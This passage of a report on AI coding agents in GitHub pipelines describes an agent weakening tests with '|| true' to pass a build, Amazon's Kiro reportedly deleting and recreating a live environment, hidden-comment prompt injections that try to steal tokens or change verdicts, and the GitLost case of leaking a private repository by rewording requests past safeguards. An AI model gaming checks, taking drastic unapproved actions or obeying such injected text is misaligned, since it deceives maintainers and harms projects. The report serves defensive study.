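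| Use | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Someone steers what an AI tool writes | 374 | A note asks Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
| A project restricts or identifies agents | 345 | A form tells agents to leave the section for humans alone |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | A false update tells an agent to reveal its credentials |

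In two thirds of the cases, then, projects are addressing their own agents. This use grew fivefold between June and September, while attacks had no clear trend.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, and two language models narrowed them down to 13,141. Of those, 7,890 contained only text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. The models had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks, but only 32 were, so a count based on the models' labels alone would have been far too high.

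Even the harmless uses create a weakness, because anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same hidden marker that a project's agents use. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker could try to forge. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they didn't test whether the agents check who wrote one. A label that only maintainers can set would be safer.

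### Real attacks and evidence that they work

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items, and Nakibly and Babo found 4 more in READMEs. Eleven of the 43 were copies of one issue in which a single account tried to get agents to star its repositories, so there were fewer than 43 separate attempts. Six others sent data to services that security researchers often use, so some of the people behind them may have been looking for flaws to report.

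Among the more serious of the 43, nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets and eight tried to change its verdict, for example by telling an agent that screens issues to let this one through. One issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, looked like a report about special characters in a key. It contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to encode the job's GitHub token and store it under a name that resembled normal output. A later step might then have printed the encoded token, which GitHub's log filter would have missed.

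Nakibly and Babo don't report that any of the 43 attacks worked on its real target. They replayed all 43 offline against five models with simulated tools. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, followed none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, followed 8, one only partly. Small models are cheap enough to run on every new issue, so projects may well choose them for this work. None of the attacks worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments.

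Each model gave only one response to each attack, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a request. Opus, one of the stronger models, returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which blocks the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. It also returned no answer for 6 items without the hidden text.

Hidden instructions reach working agents. One project's pull request form contains a hidden request for agents to name their tool and model, and an agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined. Nakibly and Babo also report that Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues reproduced eleven injection attacks on live GitHub workflows in *GitInject* (2026). In 2025, the security company Aikido reported that Gemini CLI's repository was vulnerable to this kind of attack, and Google fixed the problem within four days. In 2026, four of the 43 attacks targeted the same repository.

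The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out visible instructions and because some attacks may also have misled GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that first screened the items. Microsoft (2026) separately observed injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors.

### GitLost

The best-known demonstration of 2026 used no HTML comment. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how researchers at the company Noma Security got an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to publish the contents of a private repository. The workflow had four relevant settings:

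- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and text.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, posing as a colleague with a routine request. An automated rule assigned the issue, and the assignment started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. The researchers needed no password or special access. They took only a README from the private repository, but an agent that can read a private repository can usually read its source code too.

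GitHub had tried to prevent this. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described a design that assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container without credentials, and a firewall limits its internet access. Its posts wait until the run ends, when other software checks that the workflow allows that kind of post and removes any secrets. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job looks for prompt injection and leaked secrets before anything is posted.

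These checks are much better at detecting passwords than private documents. A README looks like any other text, and this workflow allowed the agent to post comments. Levi reports that GitHub's safeguards resisted at first, but that the researchers got past them by varying the request.

News reports differ on who was at fault. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats the problem as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the configuration. The configuration seems the better explanation, because GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* states that an agent's GitHub tools can read only the current repository and public ones by default, so somebody had to grant access to private repositories. Still, a team could easily grant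 that access for a good reason, such as letting the agent look up related code, without realising that strangers could then exploit it.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. It proposed a warning in the documentation, but GitHub had not added one by July and did not answer The Register's questions, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub's lockdown mode might have helped. It limits what the agent's tools show it to issues, pull requests and comments by people with write access to the repository. GitHub says this mode turns on automatically for public repositories when a workflow uses a custom token. Levi doesn't mention it, so it's unclear whether it was off or whether the issue's text reached the agent another way.

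According to Cross (2026) in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, nobody had confirmed a real attack of this kind by September. The demonstration appears to have used Noma's own repositories, so it shows what such a workflow permits but not how many organisations run one.

### What an attacker needs to steal information

To steal information through an agent, an outsider needs the agent to read outside text, have access to something private, and have a way to send it out. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and applied it to a similar GitHub attack in May 2025. Agents in pipelines easily meet all three conditions, because they read strangers' issues, hold a token and can post comments. Removing any one of them blocks the theft:

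| What the bookshop removes | How | What an attacker could still do | What the bookshop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | The agent sees only text by people who can write to the repository | Use a maintainer's stolen account | The agent can't sort strangers' reports |
| Private access | The job has no secrets and can read only public repositories | Make the agent post false or offensive comments | The agent can't look up private code |
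| A way out | The agent can only pick a label from a fixed list, and a firewall blocks the internet | Get the wrong label on an issue | The agent can't reply to anyone |

For an agent that labels issues, removing private access usually interferes least with its work, since it rarely needs private data to classify a bug report. The limit has to be set in the token's permissions, because an instruction not to read private repositories is only more text in the model's input, and a stranger's text could override it.

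Blocking every route by which data can leave the pipeline is hard. Strangers can read the workflow logs of a public repository, so a job that prints private data leaks it even if the agent never posts a comment. A web request can also carry data out in its URL.

Blocking outside text doesn't prevent accidental leaks, because an agent needs only access to private material and a way to send it out. In the leak of 13,000 internal screenshots, nobody had to trick the agents. Glow's *PixelLeak* explains that developers ask agents to attach screenshots of their changes for review, and the agents posted them publicly.

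The three conditions also cover only theft, but an agent that can change code can do damage without reading anything private. One of the 43 attacks was a request for a new command in a small game's repository. It contained hidden instructions to give the requester a million points whenever somebody used the command, and to keep this secret during review. The prompt in Amazon Q was likewise meant to delete files rather than steal them.

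The bookshop can run the agent that answers strangers and the agent that works with private code as separate jobs. The agent that reads issues passes on only a label from a fixed list, because a written summary could include a stranger's instructions to the agent with more access. Nothing important should depend on the label alone, since a stranger can influence it.

### How many projects limit their agents

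Ogenrwot and colleagues checked the safeguards in 9,265 current agent workflows. Of the workflows triggered by an issue or comment, 85 percent limit who can start them. This keeps a stranger from running the agent directly, but the agent still reads the stranger's text if a maintainer starts it on the stranger's issue.

Only 19 percent of these workflows set the token's permissions in the file. The rest use the repository's default, which in an older project may still be the full write access that Nx had. Another 327 agent workflows use `pull_request_target`, the trigger behind the Nx attack, and only 55 percent of those limit who can start them. These figures come only from the workflow files, so some projects may have protections set elsewhere.

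Projects also set limits in the agents' own configuration files, which can list the commands an agent may run without asking. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined a September scan of 2,660 public repositories that had set up at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and tool connections. They found a risky setting in 409 of them (15.4 percent).

The most common problem, found in 260 repositories, was an outside tool with no version number. In a Model Context Protocol configuration file, a line such as `npx -y @scope/server` can download the newest version of a package. If an attacker takes over that package, the agent may start the attacker's code the next time it runs. About a quarter of the repositories that configured outside tools had this problem.

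Another 67 repositories had settings that approved very broad commands in advance. For example, the entry `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program without asking. In 101 repositories, a skill included a similar approval, though in Claude Code such an approval lasts only until the user's next message. These settings matter more when the agent reads outside text, because a permission request might be a developer's only chance to notice an injected command.

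Kapner and colleagues found the repositories through topic labels, curated lists and marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent tools, so the 15.4 percent figure doesn't describe GitHub as a whole. They also checked only what the files declare, not whether anyone's agent was exposed in use. A broad permission may be reasonable on a test machine with no credentials.

They withdrew 62 findings in which their scanner had wrongly flagged permission to run `find`, a file-search command that can also start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, this permission doesn't cover starting other programs or deleting files. A separate program written to check the scanner had made the same error, because both read the files correctly but applied the wrong meaning to the setting.

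## Who reviews AI-written deployment changes: open-source projects and Amazon

An agent's safe settings last only until somebody merges a change that weakens them, so it matters who reviews such changes first. Soualhi and Suleiman looked at pull requests that agents made to open-source projects in the summer of 2025 and that changed both a program and its deployment files. Roughly half were merged without a visible review or comment from another person, compared with about one in five similar pull requests by people.

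### How the comparison worked

Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The public collection AIDev supplied 21,855 of them, all by AI agents. MOSAIC-3M, also public, supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people.

About 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests in each collection were mixed, meaning they changed both application code and deployment files. For example, an agent that adds PDF price lists to the bookshop's order service might write Python code and also edit the workflow that tests it. Roughly three quarters of the mixed changes included a pipeline file, fewer than a fifth included a container file, and a tenth or fewer included a cloud template.

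In the unadjusted data, changes to application code in a project's `src` folder merged in a median of 15 minutes, while those that also included deployment files took a median of 41 hours. Much of that gap could be because these mixed changes tend to be larger and come from different agents and projects.

Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each mixed change with an application-only change by the same agent. The two changes had to match in programming language group, part of the project, and whether they included tests. Among the candidates, they chose the one with the closest number of application files. The changes in each pair therefore differ mainly in whether they include deployment files. About 30 percent of the mixed changes were too large to have a good match, which left 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M, plus 79 pairs of changes by people.

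The paper's causal claim is too strong because the two changes in a pair can come from different projects. One project may merge everything within minutes while another requires two approvals. A few projects can also dominate data like this. For example, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AIDev collection of 33,596 agent pull requests, 8,913 of which came from a single repository.

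### Longer waits in one collection but not the other

In the AIDev dataset, changes that mixed application code with deployment files took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for the application-only changes they were paired with. After adjusting for the size of the change and the project's popularity, Soualhi and Suleiman estimate that deployment files made merging take 3.24 times as long. This estimate covers all 687 pairs, including changes that merged without review, although their summary describes it as the delay for reviewed changes.

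The typical delay was smaller than these figures suggest. The median difference within pairs was only about 50 minutes. Both results can hold because merge times formed two clusters. Mixed changes merged in a median of 26 minutes without review and took about two days with it. The overall median falls between the clusters, so it can shift by many hours if slightly more changes wait for a reviewer.

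Mixed changes in MOSAIC-3M showed no clear delay. They merged in a median of 2.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the changes they were paired with, but with only 80 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The collections also cover different agents. Copilot and Codex wrote about three quarters of AIDev's mixed changes, while Claude Code and Devin, another coding agent, wrote about three quarters of MOSAIC-3M's. Both results may be right if maintainers handle these tools differently.

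The type of file also affected merging time. In AIDev, pipeline files multiplied it by about 3.8 and cloud templates by 2.7, but container files had no measurable effect. Maintainers may consider a Dockerfile less risky than a workflow, or easier to read. A long wait isn't evidence of careful review, since the pull request may be waiting for a maintainer to have time or for someone to fix a failed build.

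### Who gets a review

Soualhi and Suleiman counted a merge as silent if nobody except the author had reviewed or commented on the pull request. They ignored comments by bots. The table shows the share of silent merges among the paired changes.

| Author and collection | Application files only | Application and deployment files |
|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
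| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |

Deployment files should attract more attention than application code, but they evidently don't bring in a reviewer reliably. In AIDev, they attracted slightly more attention. In MOSAIC-3M, silent merges were more common for deployment files (45 of 80) than for application code (34 of 80), though the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

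Who wrote the change seems to matter more. In MOSAIC-3M, agents' mixed changes were merged silently about three times as often as people's. The researchers didn't pair agents' changes with people's, so some of this gap may come from differences between projects.

In a sample of 2,232 pull requests from accounts with no formal connection to the project, people's pull requests got a review 82.7 percent of the time and agents' 63.6 percent. Soualhi and Suleiman drew the sample from MOSAIC-3M, and it covers all kinds of changes, not just deployment changes. They were testing whether agents' pull requests get fewer reviews because project owners use agents for their own work and merge it without asking anyone.

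The paper reports this as 63.7 percent lower odds of review for agents. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- people: 82.7 ÷ 17.3 ≈ 4.8
- agents: 63.6 ÷ 36.4 ≈ 1.7

The agents' odds of getting a review are a bit over a third of the people's, and adjusting for size, tests and popularity hardly changes that. The 63.7 percent lower odds mean that agents were about 23 percent less likely to get a review, which is still a large difference for work by outsiders.

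It's also uncertain how many of these agents were outsiders. Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts. GitHub's data may then show an account with no connection to the project, even though a maintainer with full rights asked for the change and may have checked it.

Maintainers seem to take longer over changes that are openly about security. Siddiq and colleagues used titles and descriptions to identify 1,293 such pull requests by agents. These took a median of 3.9 hours to merge, compared with 7 minutes for other agent pull requests. Maintainers merged 61.5 percent of them, compared with 77.3 percent of the others.

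However, most of the gap in merge rates comes from which agents wrote the changes. Codex's pull requests merge far more often than most, and few of them concern security. If each agent's security changes had merged as often as its other changes, the overall rate for security changes would still have been only about 64 percent. The mix of agents probably also explains part of the difference in waiting time.

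Reviewing labelled security work with extra care doesn't catch dangerous changes that lack the label. The workflow that led to the Nx theft was a title check, which nobody would have labelled as security work. Labelled changes can also add flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found that 15.4 percent of 675 such changes added at least one scanner finding, with about the same share among merged and rejected changes.

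### Review that leaves no trace

In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, a merge would count as silent if a maintainer read every line of the pull request but left no comment. The data also don't include conversations by video call or private message.

This probably affects agents' work more than people's, because a developer who asks an agent for a change may watch it work, correct it along the way and read the result before merging. A typical paired change in MOSAIC-3M had four application files and one deployment file, which somebody could read properly in half an hour. So somebody must have read some of the silent merges, though the data can't show how many.

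A check by the person who requested the change is weaker than an independent review. That person already wants the feature and may trust the AI tool too much, as some participants in Perry and colleagues' study did. They may also look for the change they requested and overlook an extra permission that came with it.

The results may also be out of date, because agents have improved a lot since July 2025 and maintainers may have become more careful or more relaxed. Claude Code is nearly absent from AIDev's results because the collection lacked the lists of changed files for 5,004 Claude Code pull requests, about 95 percent of them. GitHub doesn't supply these lists for very large changes, so the few pull requests that remain probably aren't typical.

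The study also includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out cases where a reviewer rejected a bad change. It didn't measure review of pull requests that changed only deployment files, which were about as common as mixed ones. A pull request that edits only the bookshop's Terraform file can expose the database just as easily as a mixed one.

### When an agent edits the tests that judge its change

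Maintainers who merge quickly often rely on the pipeline's automatic tests. If the pull request also changes the pipeline, that reliance becomes circular. Suppose an agent adds the PDF feature to the bookshop's program and one of the tests fails. The agent's instructions are to get the build to pass, so it edits the workflow:

```yaml
- name: Run the tests
  run: pytest || true
```

The added `|| true` makes the step succeed even when the tests fail. With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the pull request's version of the workflow, so the pull request page shows a green tick. A maintainer who looks only at the tick will merge the broken feature. Every later pull request will then pass this step too, including those written by people.

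Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification. An outsider can also do it on purpose by changing a workflow to run their own commands, which security researchers call poisoned pipeline execution. An agent may do it without bad intent, by skipping a test that really is unreliable or limiting the tests to one folder because the full set takes too long. In either case, the tick no longer means what the maintainer thinks it does.

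The study shows that this could easily happen, because agents' mixed changes usually touch pipeline files and often merge without visible review. It classified files by name and location and didn't check whether any edit had weakened a test, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Many of the edits were probably harmless, such as adding a step for a new library.

The paper recommends requiring a person's approval for any change to sensitive folders. On GitHub, the bookshop could list the people responsible for each folder in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

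```text
/.github/     @bookshop/operations
/terraform/   @bookshop/operations
/k8s/         @bookshop/operations
```

A setting on the main branch then blocks the merge until someone from the operations team approves. GitHub reads this file from the branch that the pull request would change, so an agent can't avoid the rule by removing it in the same pull request. The approver should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task.

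The bookshop could also ask for pipeline changes in a separate pull request. The existing workflow can then test the new feature, and the operations team gets a short change to read instead of one line among several hundred. Neither rule guarantees a good decision, since Nx already required approval from an owner of the affected code and its faulty title check still passed review.

### Why a passing build says little about security

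Agents' pipeline changes seem to run about as reliably as their other work. Ghaleb collected 99,930 workflow runs from agents' pull requests. When the pull request changed a GitHub Actions file, 75.59 percent of the runs succeeded, compared with 74.87 percent when it didn't. The difference is so small that it could be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code, and suggests that most pipeline changes may not need extra scrutiny.

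The figures support the conclusion about whether the files run, but not the advice about scrutiny, because an unnecessary permission doesn't make a run fail, and the flaw in the Nx title check wouldn't have either. The bookshop's workflow with `|| true` would also count as a success, so some successful pipeline changes may be edits that made the checks easier to pass.

Many deployment steps, such as the bookshop's Terraform run, also happen only after the merge, so a successful run on the pull request can't show that the deployment will work, let alone that it is safe.

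Even as a measure of reliability, the success rate depends on which runs a researcher counts. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, also started from AIDev, but counted only uncancelled runs that the agents had triggered. They found a success rate of 93 percent for Copilot, compared with Ghaleb's 69 and 75 percent. For Codex they found 94 percent, compared with Ghaleb's 64, though they had only 180 Codex runs.

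In Ghaleb's study, pipeline files made up 1.1 percent of the files that agents changed. The study's summary gives 3.25 percent, but that figure covers all YAML files, including Kubernetes manifests and ordinary settings, and only about a third of those concerned pipelines. About 7 percent of the agents' pull requests changed at least one pipeline file. This share is higher because many pull requests change only one or two such files among a lot of other code.

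Maintainers merged 67.8 percent of the pull requests with pipeline changes and 71.8 percent of the rest. They may have been more cautious about pipelines, or the pipeline changes may have been slightly worse. Copilot was an exception. Maintainers merged 59 percent of its pull requests with pipeline changes and 41 percent of its other pull requests. Ghaleb takes this as a sign that Copilot is good at configuration, but it may have had easier pipeline tasks.

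### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

Open-source projects publicly record who commented on a change, but companies' reviews are private, so outsiders usually hear about them only after something breaks. This happened twice at Amazon in the winter of 2025–26, and Amazon disputed the press account both times.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. In the main case, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes in mid-December, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment here is the set of cloud resources that a service runs on. Rebuilding one is a reasonable way to fix a test system, but it takes a live service offline until the rebuild finishes.

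The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error" and described a much smaller event than the headlines suggested.

| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system used by customers, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, briefly and in one of 39 regions |
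| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Somebody had set up a role with the wrong permissions |
| Other incidents | At least one more, involving Amazon's AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon also said that the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder. A second incident may therefore have occurred in an internal system, which would fit both the employee's account and a carefully worded denial.

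Both sides agree that a disruption affected a cost-management service in December and that an AI tool was involved, though Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence. Amazon also acknowledged that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The claims that the disruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro decided to delete the environment come from anonymous sources. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the event brief but didn't give its length or address the reported deletion.

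User error and AI can both contribute to the same incident, though, because a role with too many permissions can't delete anything until a person or program uses it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with the same role. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the reports of that statement include no figures. Even if mistakes are no more common, an agent that looks for a fix by itself may try a drastic action that the engineer never considered, and the role's limits are then the main protection.

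Nobody has said publicly who approved the change. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If so, either an engineer approved the deletion after misunderstanding or barely reading the request, or somebody had turned the requests off and nobody saw one. These failures need different remedies, so finding out which one happened matters more than the argument over blame.

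Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This is sensible because ordinary code review doesn't cover changes an agent makes directly to a running service. But The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access once and the agent then uses that access, nobody has reviewed what the agent does.

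### Amazon's reported approval rule

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

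Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents suggest that AI worried Amazon's managers more than this reply implies. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed the line before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. The two versions alone don't show whether the person removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for using generative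 AI weren't yet fully established.

The documents describe new restrictions, though perhaps not the ones in the headlines. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell announcing temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. They applied to roughly 335 critical systems, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives their length as 90 days. In the quoted passage, the restrictions depend on which system an engineer changes, not on whether AI helped. If that is the whole policy, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users even though it made changes harder to release.

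The approval rule for AI-assisted work comes from a press report that Amazon denies, so it shouldn't be cited as the company's established policy. The outages and the bad advice in one of them are better supported, since Amazon acknowledges both.

Amazon's claim that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept as stated. The wiki was outdated no matter who read it, but an engineer who opened the page might have noticed its date or an old system name, clues that an AI tool's summary can leave out. But Amazon also says that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, and that weakness would have existed without AI.

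A rule requiring senior approval for AI-assisted changes might not have caught this mistake. The engineer hadn't submitted AI-written code, so the change would have needed approval only if asking a tool for advice counted as assistance and the engineer mentioned it. The reviewer would still have had to notice that the advice was out of date. Such a rule depends on engineers saying when they used AI, and it gives them a reason not to, because they would then have to wait for a senior colleague.

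A rule based on the affected system doesn't have this problem. The bookshop's `CODEOWNERS` file requires approval for every change to the Terraform folder, whether a person, an assistant or an agent wrote it. The drawback is that senior people also have to read routine changes by careful colleagues. Their workload grows with the amount of code, and NDTV reports that the extra code Amazon's engineers were producing with AI had already caused problems in its usual review process. A company can limit this work by applying the rule only to the files and systems where a mistake would do the most damage, as Amazon's temporary restrictions reportedly did.

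## Which checks catch which failures, and what an expert must do

Even if an approval rule covers only the most sensitive files, senior people still have a lot to read. Automated checks can remove many mistakes before a reviewer opens the pull request, but each check finds only certain kinds. Suppose the bookshop asks a coding agent to let suppliers upload their price lists and to let the order service read them. The agent's pull request changes the Dockerfile, the deployment workflow and a Terraform file, and it contains six mistakes:

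| File | What the agent added | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile | An `ENV` line with the database address and its live password | Anyone who can pull the image can read the password |
| Dockerfile | `RUN pip install tabula` | This is an unrelated package with a similar name |
| Workflow | `permissions: write-all` | The job's GitHub token can change almost anything in the repository |
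| Terraform | A setting spelt `versionning` | Terraform has no such setting |
| Terraform | Public read access to the new storage bucket | Competitors can read the wholesale prices |
| Terraform | Permission for the order service to read `bookshop-backups` | The backups contain the whole customer database |

The permission to read the backups is the hardest to notice. It gives read-only access to one named bucket, so it looks like a careful use of least privilege.

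### Seven checks in order

| Check | What it catches here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scan before the commit | The password, if the scanner has a rule for database addresses | Secrets in an unknown format |
| Syntax validation | `versionning` | Valid settings with dangerous values |
| Configuration scan | Usually `write-all` and the public bucket | Access to the backups, and anything else without a rule |
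| Dependency check | Nothing, though it would catch a package with a known vulnerability | `tabula`, which is old and harmless |
| Policy as code | The public bucket, if the shop has listed which buckets may be public | Anything that nobody wrote a rule about |
| Approval by the owners of those paths | Access to the backups, if the reviewer knows what they contain | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |
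| Deployment with short-lived, narrow credentials | Changes that the job has no right to make | Harmful changes that it does have the right to make |

The secret scan comes before the commit because the repository keeps every committed version. It can run as a Git hook, a script that Git starts before it records a commit. A developer or agent can skip the hook with `--no-verify`, so the server should scan again when somebody pushes the code. Neither scan covers what the agent has already sent to its AI provider. That may include the live password, so the bookshop should probably change it even if the scan stops the commit.

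Secret scanners mostly look for the credential itself, not for unsafe ways of handling it. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners and included a manual check of 54 workflows. GitGuardian's scanner, ggshield, found only one of the four secret exposures in that sample.

The command `terraform validate` checks syntax and rejects the misspelt setting, and actionlint does a similar job for workflows. In Fares and colleagues' sample, actionlint found all 18 compatibility faults but missed the excessive permissions, command injections and exposed secrets. An excessive permission such as `write-all` is valid syntax, so a syntax check accepts it.

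A configuration scan applies general rules, while policy as code lets the bookshop write its own. A general rule against public buckets can't distinguish the price lists from the cover images, which customers need to see, but the bookshop can write a rule that only `bookshop-covers` may be public. A policy tool can read an exported Terraform preview and check what Terraform is about to create. The bookshop should keep the rules somewhere the pull request can't change them.

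A policy could also list which buckets each service may read, which would catch the access to the backups. But somebody has to write the list and keep it up to date. A practical way to start is to add a rule whenever a reviewer rejects something, so that the policy catches the same mistake next time.

Required approval depends on the right paths being in the `CODEOWNERS` file. The bookshop's version covers the workflow, Terraform and Kubernetes folders, but the Dockerfile is in the main folder and has no owner. The shop should add these lines:

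```text
/Dockerfile         @bookshop/operations
/requirements.txt   @bookshop/operations
/CLAUDE.md          @bookshop/operations
```

`CLAUDE.md` contains standing instructions for Claude Code, so a bad line in it can affect every later change. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that such files have named reviewers, as should Dockerfiles, pipeline settings and deployment scripts.

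Approval by path can miss a change to application code that makes an existing setting dangerous. If a developer adds a page that displays any file the order service can read, the service's existing permission to read the backups exposes them to customers. That pull request doesn't touch the Terraform folder, so the operations team isn't asked to approve it.

The deployment credentials are the last protection, and they mainly limit damage. If the deployment job can't change permissions, Terraform will stop with an error when it tries to give the order service access to the backups. An administrator then has to make the change by hand, and may ask why the service needs access or may grant it just to clear the error. The job probably can create buckets and set their access, so these credentials wouldn't keep the price lists private.

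All of this assumes that the checks run. When Kapelinski and colleagues scanned public container images, Trivy failed on about one in five, mostly because several copies were competing for the same cache. A pipeline should treat an unfinished scan as a failed check, because a lack of findings may just mean that the scanner crashed.

### How much configuration scanners miss

*A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger et al., 2026) tested ten scanners on 79 recommended settings. The test used 241 manifests, each secure except for one deliberate mistake, and ran every scanner with its default rules. The best scanner, KICS, covered 54 percent of the recommendations. Trivy covered 53 percent and Checkov 38 percent.

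The scanners did particularly badly on access roles and service accounts, where even the best one missed more than half of the 26 mistakes. According to the paper's text, none found more than 40 percent, but its table shows that KICS found 12, or 46 percent. The test counts all recommendations equally, though, so a scanner with low coverage may still catch most of the dangerous mistakes.

The scanners also rate severity differently. If a manifest doesn't make the container's file system read-only, one scanner rates this as informational and another as critical. A team that blocks only critical findings will therefore block different changes depending on which scanner it uses.

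Fares and colleagues compared two general scanners on workflows, using the kinds of weakness that both cover, and found a trade-off between missed weaknesses and false alarms. One scanner, zizmor, found 59 percent of the weaknesses, but only 23 percent of its warnings were correct, so a team would read about four warnings for each real weakness. The other, poutine, was right 57 percent of the time but found only 11 percent of the weaknesses.

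Semgrep, which has a few rules for injection, found 57 percent of the command injections, the kind of flaw that let the attacker into Nx. That figure is rough because the sample had only 14 command injections, in five workflows. The scanner versions were from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### How often human reviewers notice a vulnerability

People also miss a lot, especially when nobody has asked them to think about security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them professional developers, a 160-line change to review. The code registered new website users and had two flaws. If a database command failed, it wrote the user's email address and password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

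Each participant got one of four sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61 percent, but 28 out of 41 is 68 percent.)

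Adding one sentence about security to the instructions raised the detection rate, pooled across both flaws, from 12 percent to 54 percent, or about four and a half times as high. Checklists had no detectable further effect. According to the paper, people with security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Even after the instruction, roughly half of the reviewers missed each flaw. Many said they had overlooked the code or didn't know enough about the subject. Without the instruction, only one person noticed the password in the log, and that person worked at a bank that warned its staff about this mistake. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

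The experiment may overstate how well reviewers do, because only 165 of the 522 people who opened it finished, and those were probably the more careful ones. It may also understate how well they do, because the participants didn't know the project and couldn't ask anyone about it. The experiment also had no version without flaws, so the results don't show how often people looking for security problems would reject safe code.

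There seems to be no similar experiment from 2025 or 2026 with AI-written code or with deployment files. Reviewers might be more suspicious of an agent's work, or they might trust it more because its description is tidy. Until someone tests this, the 2022 figures are the best available guide, though a rough one. The bookshop can at least copy the part that worked by adding a sentence to the pull request form that asks reviewers to look for security problems. The sentence may lose its effect once reviewers have seen it many times.

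### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can reject a bad change for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, on 31 pull requests with a known vulnerability. It blocked 24 of them but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16.

In one example, a program accepted an identifier from the user without checking that it belonged to the user's own project, so one customer could open another's data. A reviewer blocked the change but objected to how the web page displayed a secret, not to the missing check. If a developer had fixed only the display, the check would still have been missing, and the change might have passed the next review.

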